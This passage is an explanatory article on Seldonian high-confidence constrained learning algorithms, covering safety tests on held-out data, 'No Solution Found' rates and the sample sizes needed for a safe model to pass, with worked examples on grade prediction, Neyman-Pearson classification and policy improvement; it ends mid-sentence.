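# How much data high-confidence constrained learners need, and how often they return no solution

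## How these learners work and why they sometimes return nothing

A machine learning algorithm takes in data and returns a model, such as a formula that predicts students' grades or a policy that sets insulin doses. Most algorithms return a model no matter how little data they receive, but a high-confidence constrained learner has to test its model first. The user sets a requirement and a confidence level in advance, and the learner returns a model only if a statistical test on held-back data supports, at that confidence level, the conclusion that the model meets the requirement. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). These learners usually return NSF when they have little data, so their practical value depends on how quickly that changes as data accumulate.

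The best-known version comes from Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his co-authors. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built a learner that proposes a new decision policy only when that policy very probably performs at least as well as a baseline the user sets. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended this from one requirement to a broad class of user-defined requirements. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, gave the full account in *Science*. Thomas and his colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who works with probabilities.

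### A constraint on predicted grades

Their running example is a university that wants to predict applicants' grades. For each of 43,303 students in Brazil, the data include nine entrance exam scores and the grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, on a four-point scale. Standard regression methods predicted grades that were on average too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the group's plain-language overview, reports a difference of about 0.3 grade points between the two mean errors.

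Suppose the user will tolerate a difference of at most 0.05. Write θ for a model, ŷ for its prediction and Y for the grade the student really gets. The user's requirement then becomes a function:

g(θ) = | E[ŷ − Y, women] − E[ŷ − Y, men] | − 0.05

Here E is the average over all applicants, including future ones. The behavioral constraint is g(θ) ≤ 0. A model with a true gap of 0.03 has g(θ) = −0.02 and satisfies the constraint, while a model with a true gap of 0.30 has g(θ) = 0.25 and violates it.

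Nobody can compute g(θ) exactly, because nobody has data on the whole population. So the user also chooses an error allowance δ, say 0.05, and the designer of the algorithm has to guarantee that

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data set, a is the algorithm and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns from D.

The probability in this formula comes from the random sampling of the training data D. Any given model either keeps the gap within 0.05 or does not. If the algorithm ran once on each of a thousand data sets of the same size from the same population, with δ = 0.05, no more than about fifty runs should return a model that breaks the constraint. The function g may contain a probability of its own. For example, a hospital could require that a tumor classifier miss at most 0.1 percent of malignant cases. In that case, δ would limit the chance that the training data lead the algorithm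 to return a classifier that misses more than 0.1 percent.

Ordinary training does not solve the problem, even with unlimited data. Thomas and colleagues show this with invented job applicants. Half have true aptitudes averaging 1 and half averaging −1, and each applicant's résumé score equals their aptitude plus noise. The line that minimizes squared error is ŷ = (2/3)x, where x is the résumé score. In the stronger group, the average prediction is 2/3 and the average aptitude is 1, so the line underpredicts by 1/3 on average. In the weaker group, it overpredicts by 1/3. The gap between the two groups' average errors is 2/3, and more data only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. The user's constraint is binding here, meaning the algorithm has to give up some accuracy to satisfy it.

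### Split, choose, test once

UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the basic procedure. The algorithm first splits D at random into candidate data and safety data. (Thomas and colleagues put 20 percent into the candidate data in their regression algorithms.) It then chooses a single model, the candidate solution, using only the candidate data. Next it runs the safety test, which uses only the safety data to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns NSF.

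For the grades, the bound works as follows. The algorithm pairs each woman in the safety data with a man and subtracts one prediction error from the other. The average of these m differences estimates the gap. To allow for bad luck in the sample, the algorithm adds a safety width to the average. One choice of width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known range b:

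upper bound = average + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Since the gap could favor either sex, the algorithm computes two such bounds, one in each direction, and assigns δ/2 to each. The candidate passes if both bounds are at most 0.05.

The algorithm fails when it returns a model that violates the constraint. A candidate that violates the constraint can pass only if the upper bound falls below the true value, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to δ. The failure rate is the chance of choosing such a candidate times the chance that it passes, so it is at most δ. This guarantee holds however the algorithm chooses the candidate, and a poor choice only raises the chance of NSF.

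Hoeffding's inequality is general but gives wide intervals, because the width depends on the largest possible error, b, and not on the spread in the data. Many designers therefore use Student's t-test, which replaces b with the observed standard deviation and assumes that the average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call the result quasi-Seldonian, since its guarantee is only as good as that approximation. In the invented applicant problem, with a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its error rate still stayed below δ, though that may not hold for other problems. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh had already tested the approximation on a skewed distribution, where the t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5 percent and rose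 towards it as the sample grew. They warn that it can exceed 5 percent on some distributions.

### Why the test needs untouched data

Setting data aside looks wasteful. The alternative would be to use every record both to search for a model and to test it.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh explain why searching over just two policies can raise the error rate. A single test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability up to δ. If the algorithm tests both policies on the same data and returns whichever passes, it errs whenever either test errs, so its error probability can reach 2δ. For a larger set of models Θ, the upper bound on this probability is the smaller of 1 and δ times the number of models. With twenty bad models and δ = 0.05, the bound is already 1. Even if the twenty tests were independent, the chance that at least one bad model passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.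 The tests share data, so their errors overlap and the real probability may be lower, but a linear formula with nine adjustable weights has infinitely many possible models, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Searching also makes a false pass more likely than choosing a model at random would, because the search looks for the most accurate model that seems to pass, and where accuracy and fairness conflict, many such models seem to pass only because of quirks in the sample.

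Testing a single model once on fresh data avoids all this, but the rule is easy to break. The inventors' own 2015 paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, contains a related error. It describes running the algorithm repeatedly and adding each approved policy to a list, and it put the chance of ever adding a bad policy over k runs at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ and added that it may not be tight. The same bound applies when a user gets NSF, changes a setting and tries again on the same safety data until something passes. With ten attempts at δ = 0.05, the probability of error can be as high as 0.5.

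### What an NSF output means

Thomas and colleagues add NSF to the list of things the algorithm may return and define g(NSF) to be at most zero, so returning NSF never counts as a violation. They point out that an algorithm that returns NSF on every data set therefore meets every constraint and is "trivially Seldonian". Such an algorithm is useless, so the guarantee alone cannot distinguish a good learner from a useless one. The no-solution rate, which is the probability over data sets of a given size that the algorithm returns NSF, distinguishes them.

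The no-solution rate also affects how far a user can trust a returned model. δ limits how often the algorithm returns a bad model across all data sets, including those that lead to NSF. If the algorithm returns a model from only one data set in ten and δ = 0.05, half of the returned models could be bad without violating the guarantee. When solutions are common, the share of returned models that are bad is close to the share of all data sets that lead to a bad model.

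An NSF result does less harm when an existing system can stay in place. A patient whose insulin algorithm returns NSF keeps the doctor's original treatment plan. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), which applies the method to online marketing, describes a similar situation, in which a company wants to tune a fixed policy already in service without making it worse. But a university that has never ranked applicants has no existing system to keep and must still admit students. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not suit such cases. When data run short, they would rather weaken the guarantee than drop the constraint and fit an ordinary regression. For example, the weaker guarantee could require only that no outsider could show from the same data, with high confidence, that the model breaks the limit.

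An NSF can come about in quite different ways.

Sometimes no model can satisfy the user's constraints. In the invented applicant problem, a user might require both the mean predictions and the mean prediction errors to be nearly equal across the two groups. The difference in mean predictions minus the difference in mean errors always equals the difference in mean aptitudes, which is 2, so for any model at least one of the first two differences must be 1 or more in size. NSF is therefore the correct output, however much data there is. Because every model violates the constraints, a valid test will wrongly accept one on at most a fraction δ of data sets, whatever their size.

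At other times the candidate meets the limit, but there are too few safety data to show it. A model with a true gap of 0.03 has a margin of 0.02 below the limit of 0.05. If the safety width is 0.04, the upper bound will usually exceed the limit and the model will fail. The width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of safety records, so enough data will remove this obstacle, though a smaller margin requires more.

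The remaining possibility is that acceptable models exist but the algorithm chose a poor candidate. This can happen if it ignores the test when choosing. In the applicant problem, the most accurate line has a gap of 0.67, so with a tolerance of 0.1 it will fail almost every time. More data do not help, because they only bring the algorithm closer to that line. The usual remedy is to choose only among models that the algorithm predicts will pass, based on the candidate data. The algorithm can still overfit, however. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh observed that when records were scarce, it found a policy that looked excellent and seemed certain to pass but then failed on the safety data. This problem fades as the candidate data grow.

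The user sees the same message whatever the cause, but the numbers behind the test can help identify it. If the average on the safety data is within the limit and only the margin added for confidence pushes it over, the likely cause is a shortage of data. If the average itself is over the limit, either the candidate is poor or the request is impossible, and it takes further work to tell which. Anyone who adjusts the algorithm after looking at these numbers needs new safety data for the next test.

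### Three curves

One run on one data set reveals little about these algorithms, so researchers run them many times at each of many data sizes. They then plot the performance of the returned models, the solution rate (one minus the no-solution rate) and the failure rate against the amount of data. The documentation of the Seldonian Toolkit, a set of Python libraries for building such learners, calls these the "Three Plots".

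UMass Amherst's *Plotting*, another of the group's tutorials, gives a small example using regression on synthetic data, where the mean squared error must lie between 1.25 and 2.0. The lower limit deliberately conflicts with ordinary least squares, which would push the error below it. The tutorial ran the t-test algorithm 1,000 times at each size from 32 to 65,536 records and tested every returned model on fresh data about 100 times the size of the largest training set. The algorithm returned nothing at the smallest sizes, then its solution rate rose and leveled off around 80 percent. The failure rate never exceeded 0.005, against an allowance of 0.1 for each constraint. Least squares returned a model every time but frequently broke the lower limit.

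Each curve is misleading if read alone. An algorithm that always returns NSF would have a failure rate of zero. The performance curve averages only the runs that returned a solution, so at small data sizes it describes a selected minority of data sets. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, plot a house-price example in which the performance curve has no points below roughly 1,000 records because there were no models to score.

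With real records, nobody knows the true value of g, so the failure rate has to be estimated using a substitute for it. The toolkit resamples the one available data set, with replacement, and treats that data set as if it were the population. For their grade classifiers, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets at each size and scored the results on a larger sample of the remaining students. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and single test to language models, which are much larger, using prompts as the data and still returning NSF when the evidence is insufficient.

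## How much test data a safe model needs in order to pass

An algorithm's solution rate depends on which candidates it chooses and on how often an acceptable candidate passes the safety test. The second factor can be calculated. If the algorithm chose a model before using the safety data, and the model satisfies the constraint with a margin of Δ, so that g(θ) = −Δ, a few lines of algebra give the number of safety records the model needs to pass.

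### From margin to sample size

Suppose the safety data give n independent measurements of g for this model. In the grades example, each measurement is one pair's difference in prediction errors, minus the limit of 0.05. The measurements average about −Δ, and all lie within a range of width b. The model passes if their average plus the Hoeffding width, b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), is at most zero.

If the average always came out at exactly −Δ, the model would pass as soon as the width shrank to Δ. But the average varies from sample to sample, and roughly half the time it lands above −Δ. The margin therefore has to hold a second allowance, for the model's own bad luck. Write β for the no-solution rate that the user will put up with for this model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average exceeds −Δ by more than b·√(ln(1/β)/(2n)) with probability at most β. So the model passes with probability at least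 1 − β if both widths fit inside the margin:

b·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + b·√( ln(1/β) / (2n) ) ≤ Δ

Solving for n gives

n ≥ b² · ( √ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β) )² / (2Δ²)

The t-test leads to a formula of the same shape. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurements, and let z(q) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, so that z(0.95) = 1.645. In large samples the two widths are σ·z(1−δ)/√n and σ·z(1−β)/√n, and

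n ≈ σ² · ( z(1−δ) + z(1−β) )² / Δ²

This is the standard sample-size formula for a one-sided test of a mean, and online calculators such as Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean* use it. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. For a fixed candidate, the solution rate is the power of the safety test, and the margin is the difference to detect. In an exercise from WISE's *Power*, a page for statistics students, a test with 25 cases and an error allowance of 0.05 has a power of about 80 percent when the true mean lies half a standard deviation from the reference value.

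Safety tests usually have to detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation. For Δ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, which means the model should pass nine times in ten, the Hoeffding formula gives about 2,110 records if the measurements have a range of b = 1. The t-test formula gives about 308 records if σ = 0.3.

Part of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread. Measurements within a range of 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and at that spread the t-test would need about 856 records. The rest of the difference, from 856 to 2,110, is slack in the inequality. Such slack can be large in other distribution-free bounds too. When Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tried a different one on skewed data at a permitted error rate of 5 percent, it made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size from 20 to 2,000. A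 test that makes far fewer errors than permitted requires more data than the requested confidence level needs. Thomas and colleagues concede that fully guaranteed algorithms like their Hoeffding version "tend to require too much data to be practical".

The margin matters most, because n grows with 1/Δ². The table keeps δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

| Margin Δ | Hoeffding, b = 1 | t-test, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
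| 0.10 | 528 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 2,110 | 308 |
| 0.025 | 8,441 | 1,233 |
| 0.01 | 52,756 | 7,708 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required test data in both columns. Raising the confidence level takes much less extra data, because δ enters only through a logarithm or, in the t-test, through a quantile that grows even more slowly. At a margin of 0.05, cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 raises the Hoeffding figure from 2,110 to about 2,917 and the t-test figure from 308 to about 536. A user who is short of data will therefore gain more from a slightly looser limit than from a much larger δ.

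### How fast the no-solution rate falls

The Hoeffding formula can also run in the other direction, from a number of records to a no-solution rate. The width equals the margin when n = b²·ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²), which is about 600 records in the example. Around that size the model passes roughly half the time. Beyond it,

no-solution rate ≤ exp( −( Δ·√(2n)/b − √ln(1/δ) )² )

At 2,110 records this bound is 0.1. Doubling the data to 4,220 records lowers it to about 0.0003, and doubling again lowers it to roughly one in seven billion. For large n, the exponent grows almost in proportion to n, at a rate approaching 2Δ²/b² per record. This rate is 0.005 in the example, so once n is large, about every 460 extra records divide the bound by ten.

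With the t-test, the no-solution rate falls in the same way but with fewer records. The model passes half the time at about 97 records. The no-solution rate is 10 percent at 308 records, about 0.6 percent at 616 and about one in 75,000 at 1,232, though the normal approximation is least reliable that far into the tail.

For a fixed model with a real margin, the outcome is uncertain only over a fairly narrow range of data sizes. If a learner has several times the data that the formula gives for a plausible margin and still returns NSF, a shortage of safety data is unlikely to be the reason, and the candidate probably has a smaller margin than the user hoped. The chance of failing the test declines exponentially only if the margin stays the same as the data grow. A model exactly at the constraint's limit passes with probability of about δ at any sample size, and a binding constraint tends to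 push candidates towards that limit.

### The part that no method can avoid

A better test would need fewer of these records, but any test would need some of them.

The simplest case is normally distributed measurements with a known σ. A valid safety test can approve a model that sits at the limit with probability at most δ. The guarantee strictly covers only models over the limit, but the probability of approval changes smoothly, so the same cap applies at the limit itself. Among tests that respect this cap, the one that gives a model with margin Δ the best chance of passing comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It compares how probable the data would be if g were −Δ with how probable they would be if g were 0, and approves the model if the ratio is high enough. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* states the lemma in terms of power, which here is the model's chance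 of passing, and says that no other test with the same or a smaller error allowance can have more.

For normal data, this likelihood ratio rises steadily as the sample average falls, so the best possible test approves the model whenever the average is low enough. The formula with σ and z is based on this test. In the example, every method that works from the same measurements therefore needs at least 308 records. The t-test must also estimate σ, but with a few hundred records this adds only a record or two to the requirement. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* gives the t-test's exact power, which follows a noncentral t distribution.

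No test can achieve a faster exponential decline. *A Survey on Error Exponents in Distributed Hypothesis Testing* covers the general problem of how fast the miss probability can fall with n while the other error stays under a cap. For normal data, the fastest possible rate is Δ²/(2σ²) per record, and the one-sided test achieves it.

The floor applies to a given set of measurements, so a method that produces less noisy measurements of g lowers σ and therefore the floor. Judging a new decision policy from records of an old one can raise the floor, because the algorithm has to reweight the records, which can make σ very large.

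### Rare outcomes and the clean record

Many constraints limit how often something bad happens, as with the hospital's 0.1 percent limit on missed malignant tumors. Each measurement is then a yes or a no, and even a record with no bad outcomes, the best possible evidence, may not be enough for a safe model to pass.

Call the limit α. A model whose true rate of bad outcomes is just above α should almost never pass. But it still produces n clean cases in a row with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. If that probability is larger than δ, a test that accepted clean records would accept this model too often. So a clean record can count as sufficient only when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

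n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95 percent confidence, a limit of 5 percent requires at least 59 test cases, and the hospital's limit of 0.1 percent requires at least 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the minimum at 95 percent confidence.

An exact binomial test needs only this minimum. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs far more, because its width does not shrink for rare events, even though they vary little. With b = 1, a model with no recorded violations passes a 5 percent limit only after about 600 cases, and a 0.1 percent limit only after about 1.5 million.

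The t-test has the opposite problem, because it can pass a model on too little data. If every case is clean, the standard deviation is zero, so the width is zero too, and a model would pass after two clean cases. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and a model's true rate is 6 percent. With 20 safety records, all 20 are clean 29 percent of the time, so the model passes at nearly six times the permitted δ of 0.05. A t-test on rare outcomes therefore needs the minimum number of records to be enforced separately.

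Requiring no bad outcomes also rejects many acceptable models. With 59 cases and a limit of 5 percent, a model with a true rate of 1 percent has no bad outcomes only 55 percent of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it needs 153 cases, with which the exact test allows up to three bad outcomes. A model with a true rate of 2.5 percent, half the limit, needs roughly 500 cases for the same chance of passing.

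The same minimum appears in a branch of statistics called Neyman-Pearson classification, which developed separately from Seldonian algorithms. Its aim is to keep the more serious of two errors, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, below α with high probability, while making the other error as rare as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2018) devised a procedure that does this for any classifier that gives each case a score. It holds out some cases from the critical class, ranks their scores and places the decision threshold at one of them, chosen so that the chance of exceeding α is at most δ. The strictest threshold available is the highest held-out score, and the chance that even this one is too lax is (1 − α)ⁿ. The minimum follows at once, and it is again 59 for 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. (The formula gives 29 cases for a limit of 10 percent with δ = 0.05, and 45 for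 a limit of 5 percent with δ = 0.1. The published paper prints these two figures the wrong way round.)

Their simulations show why the allowance for luck is needed. In one, they set the threshold for each of 1,000 classifiers so that the observed error was as close as possible to 5 percent without exceeding it. The true error was above 5 percent for 30.8 percent of these classifiers, compared with 3.1 percent when they chose thresholds with their own procedure.

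Large data sets can fall short of the minimum because only the critical cases count. Tong and colleagues also worked with records from the Early Warning Project, which tries to predict state-led mass killings. Of the 6,364 usable country-year records, only 60 preceded a mass killing. Their procedure holds out half of these critical cases, or 30, for testing. By the formula, 30 clean cases cannot support any limit below about 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

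A designer can remove the minimum sample size by assuming more about the data. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, used a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of mesothelioma, the class they treated as critical. The usual method would need 59 held-out cases. They instead assumed that the measurements in each class follow a normal distribution with a common pattern of correlations. Under that assumption, the center and spread of a few scores are enough to estimate the whole distribution, including the extreme tail where no case has yet appeared, so a threshold can be set at any sample size. If the tail is heavier than the normal curve, the true error will exceed the limit more often than δ allows, and 31 cases are too few to reveal the heavier tail. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm that uses the t-test likewise needs less data, but its guarantee depends on an assumption.

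When a harm is very rare, the minimum amount of data can be too large for a direct test to be practical. RAND, the research organization, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers traveled nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade article on RAND's report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles for them. Constraining a more common event can therefore make a test feasible, as long as its rate rises and falls with that of the rare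 one.

### Small groups, two-sided limits and several constraints

The n in these formulas counts measurements, and getting one measurement can require many records. The hospital's limit applies only to malignant tumors, so if one scan in a hundred shows a malignant tumor, collecting 2,995 malignant cases requires about 300,000 scans.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. The algorithms of Thomas and colleagues work with pairs, so they get only as many measurements as the smaller group has members. With equal groups, 308 pairs take 616 safety records. If women make up a tenth of the data, 308 pairs take 3,080. Pairing also loses some information, because most of the men go unused. With 100 women and 900 men whose errors have the same spread, directly comparing the two group averages would give 44 percent less variance than using 100 pairs, and would cut the requirement by the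 same share. Even an unlimited number of men could only halve the variance, because the variance from the 100 women would remain.

When the gap is limited in both directions, the margin Δ can't be larger than the limit, so with a tolerance of 0.05 even a model with no gap has Δ = 0.05. Such a model can also fail by bad luck in either direction, so each side gets half of β. Thomas and colleagues halve δ as well. With both halved, the t-test in the example needs about 468 pairs instead of 308.

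Halving δ is cautious, and it is unnecessary for a single fixed candidate. A model that breaks the limit does so on only one side, and it is returned only if it passes the test on that side. It passes that test with probability at most δ, even when each side uses the full δ. Zarathu's formula for showing that a mean lies within a tolerance of a reference value likewise uses the full error allowance on each side and halves only β. With the full δ on each side, the example needs about 390 pairs, so halving δ increases the data needed by about 20 percent.

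In the basic algorithm that UMass Amherst describes, each constraint has its own δ, and the algorithm returns a candidate model only if it passes every test. A model that violates a constraint must pass that constraint's test to be returned, so the chance of returning a model that violates any constraint is at most the largest δ. Users do not need to lower each δ when they add constraints.

Each added constraint gives a safe model another way to fail. At 308 records, a model with a margin of 0.05 on each of ten constraints passes each test 90 percent of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass all ten only 35 percent of the time. To bring the overall rate back to 90 percent, each test must fail a safe model only 1 percent of the time (β = 0.01), which takes about 568 records. The requirement less than doubles because it depends on β only through its quantile. In practice, the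 hardest constraint usually determines how many records are needed. If nine constraints have margins of 0.05 and the tenth has a margin of 0.01, the tenth alone needs about 7,700 records. When constraints conflict, satisfying one can also reduce the margin on another.

These factors multiply. The basic example needs 308 measurements, and a two-sided limit with a split δ raises that to 468 pairs. If women are a tenth of the records, collecting those pairs takes 4,680 safety records. If the algorithm also sets aside 20 percent of its data for choosing the candidate, the user has to collect about 5,850 records in all. The Hoeffding version of the same problem needs more than 33,000.

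The invented job applicants can be used to check this arithmetic, because their true distribution is known. A line with a slope of 1 has no gap between the groups, so it has the full margin of 0.1. Its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, so the standard deviation of a paired difference is about 1.41. By the two-sided formula with a split δ, this line would pass half the time with about 1,390 pairs, or roughly 3,500 applicants in all. The t-test algorithm needed about 10,000 applicants to pass half the time. The difference is most likely due to the choice of candidate, because the search for accuracy moves the slope towards 2/3, and the margin shrinks as the slope gets closer to that value.

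## Predicting the safety test while choosing a model

The sample sizes in the last section assume a fixed margin, but in practice the margin depends on which model the algorithm chooses. When the constraint is binding, the model that does best on the main objective will usually fail the safety test, as the most accurate line for the invented job applicants does. The algorithm in UMass Amherst's tutorial therefore searches only among models that it predicts will pass.

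### The predicted bound

To make this prediction, the algorithm has to estimate the safety test's upper bound before the test takes place. For the t-test, the tutorial uses

predicted bound = mean₁ + sd₁ · t(1−δ, n₂−1) / √n₂

Here mean₁ and sd₁ are the average and standard deviation of the model's measurements of g on the candidate data. The number of safety records is n₂, and t(1−δ, n₂−1) is the 1−δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n₂−1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a few hundred records. The safety test uses the same formula, but with the average and standard deviation computed on the safety data.

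The search must not use the contents of the safety records, but it may use the number of records, which gives no information about their contents. The candidate selection code in the Seldonian Toolkit takes this number as an input.

The number of pairs in the safety data matters because it determines how much the safety test will add to the average gap. Suppose a user has 385 pairs of students and puts 77 into the candidate data and 308 into the safety data. The differences in prediction error have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the limit on the gap is 0.05. The safety test will add about 0.028 to the average, so the search should accept models whose average gap in the candidate data is at most 0.022. If the search instead computed this amount from its own 77 pairs, it would add about 0.057. That is more than the limit, so the search would reject even a model with no gap.

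### A score that steers the search

Many optimizers can maximize a score but cannot handle a separate list of constraints. Powell's method, which the tutorial uses, is one of them. UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* therefore builds the prediction into the score itself, as a barrier:

score(θ) = f̂(θ), if every predicted bound is at most 0

score(θ) = −100,000 − (sum of the positive predicted bounds), otherwise

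The main objective f̂ is the negative of the mean squared error on the candidate data, so higher is better. For each line that Powell's method tries, the code computes f̂ and then checks the constraints one at a time. At the first predicted violation, it replaces the score with −100,000. It then subtracts the predicted bound of each constraint that the line is predicted to fail, including the first.

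In the tutorial's regression example, the mean squared error must be between 1.25 and 2.0. A line with an error of 1.4 scores −1.4 if the algorithm predicts that it will pass the safety test. A line with an error of 1.0 fits better but breaks the lower limit, and it scores −100,000.3 if its predicted bound is 0.3. A line that breaks the limit by less, with a predicted bound of 0.1, scores −100,000.1.

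The small difference between the last two scores guides the optimizer toward lines that pass. The search starts from the ordinary least squares line, which usually violates a binding constraint. If every failing line scored the same −100,000, the optimizer would have no way to rank them and might never reach a line that passes. The extra term raises the score as a line gets closer to passing.

Sometimes the search finds no model that is predicted to pass the safety test. It then returns a model whose total predicted violation is close to the minimum, and the algorithm runs the safety test on it anyway. The model may pass, because the prediction can overestimate the violation.

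The constant has to be lower than any score a passing model could receive. A regression on house prices in dollars would break this rule, since a typical error of $320 already gives a squared error above 100,000, and a failing model would then outscore a passing one. Thomas and colleagues avoided this in their 2017 algorithm, non-discriminatory linear regression, by basing the penalty on b, the largest possible prediction error. The algorithm minimizes its score, and a failing line scores b² plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds the limit. No line can have a mean squared error above b², so no failing line can beat a passing one.

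### High Confidence Policy Improvement

Predicting the safety test during the search goes back to *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). Its algorithm searches for a better policy, a rule for choosing actions step by step, using trajectories, which are records of complete runs under earlier policies. Because the new policy has never run, the algorithm reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions than the policy that produced it. It then computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance, and that bound must reach a baseline chosen by the user.

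Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh wrote each of their three bounds so that it could use one set of trajectories to predict the bound that a set of a different size would give. The algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories into the candidate data and searches for the policy with the highest value of

f(π) = estimated performance of π, if its predicted lower bound reaches the baseline

f(π) = predicted lower bound of π, otherwise

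This objective needs no large constant, because a policy predicted to fail the safety test scores below the baseline by definition, while a policy predicted to pass normally has an estimated performance above it. Among policies predicted to fail, a higher score means a higher predicted bound, so the search moves towards policies that are predicted to pass.

The 2015 prediction contained no buffer, and the algorithm overfitted when trajectories were scarce. Rough arithmetic shows how this can happen even with the better-behaved data of the grades example. Suppose the search compares 100 models that are exactly at the constraint's limit and have independent sampling errors. With 77 candidate pairs, each model's average has a standard error of about 0.034. The best-looking of the 100 will typically appear about 0.086 better than it is, which is three times the 0.028 needed to seem safe. Similar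 models have similar errors, which weakens the effect, but a real search compares far more than 100 models, and reweighted trajectories are noisier than the grades data.

To limit overfitting, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh kept the search close to the initial policy π₀. They searched only over mixtures of the form

mixed policy = α · π + (1 − α) · π₀

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the initial policy takes some action 40 percent of the time and α = 0.5, the mixed policy takes it between 20 and 70 percent of the time, whatever π is. This also limits the weights. The ratio between the new and old probabilities of that action is at most 1.75, whereas without mixing it could reach 2.5. Over ten such decisions the largest possible weight falls from about 9,500 to about 270, so a few lucky trajectories have less power to make a bad policy look good.

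A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out the best policies, so the algorithm chooses α by k-fold cross-validation within the candidate data, without using the safety data. For each value of α, it divides the candidate trajectories into up to 20 parts. It leaves out one part, searches for the best mixed policy on the rest, and scores that policy on the part it left out, using the same objective f. It repeats this for every part and averages the scores. A value of α that allows overfitting gets a low average because its policies do well on the data used to choose them but poorly on the part left out. The algorithm takes the α with the highest average and repeats the search on all the candidate data.

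Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested the batch algorithm on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They set δ to 0.05 and the baseline to the estimated performance of the initial policy, and averaged 100 runs at each of four data sizes: 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. Only one of the three bounds, a distribution-free one, gives an exact guarantee. With that bound and no cross-validation, the algorithm never changed the policy at 50 trajectories and produced improvements at 900. Cross-validation reduced that number to 400. Because the experiment used only four sizes, the algorithm may have needed fewer than 900 trajectories without cross-validation, so the saving may be smaller than 500.

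The t-test needed less data than the distribution-free bound. A bootstrap bound, which estimates the uncertainty of an average by repeatedly resampling the data, needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three reached an optimal policy.

Cross-validation requires a full policy search for every part of the data and every α. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh thought this wasted computing time once data were plentiful, and in the repeated version of their algorithm they stopped cross-validating after the first improvement.

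### Buffers

Later Seldonian algorithms mostly use a safeguard that takes less computation. They add a buffer to the predicted bound, so a candidate must meet the constraint by a wider margin during the search than in the safety test.

Non-discriminatory linear regression uses Hoeffding's inequality in its safety test. Its search adds b·√(ln(1/δ)/n₂), which is √2 times the test's width. Thomas and colleagues explain that if the search predicts too low a bound, the algorithm will often return NSF when it could safely have returned a solution.

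Their t-test algorithms double the width instead. UMass Amherst says that the plain prediction can work well when the objective and the constraint are aligned, but tends to be overconfident when they conflict, probably because the search overfits the candidate data. The tutorial calls the doubling "a hack", and the factor of two does not come from a calculation.

Both multipliers depend only on the size of the safety data. But the error in mean₁ depends on the size of the candidate data, n₁, and a small candidate set gives a poor estimate however large the safety set is. *Variants*, a page in the documentation of the open-source fair-seldonian code, describes a buffer that treats these two sources of uncertainty separately. With measurements in a range of 1, the search adds

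√( ln(1/δ) / (2n₂) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n₁) )

The first term is the width that the safety test will add, and the second allows for error in the candidate average. Together they equal the test's width multiplied by 1 + √(n₂/n₁). With an even split the multiplier is 2, the same as doubling. If 20 percent of the data are candidate data, it is 3, and if 80 percent are, it is 1.5. *Variants* recommends the formula for splits of very different sizes. These multipliers support that, since doubling allows too little for error when candidate data are scarce and too much when they are plentiful.

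None of these buffers depends on how many models the search compares. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the 2025 language-model method, still chooses candidates by a version of the test's own bound, and it gives multiple comparisons as the reason for enlarging it. Its search adds the following multiple of the standard deviation of the harmfulness scores:

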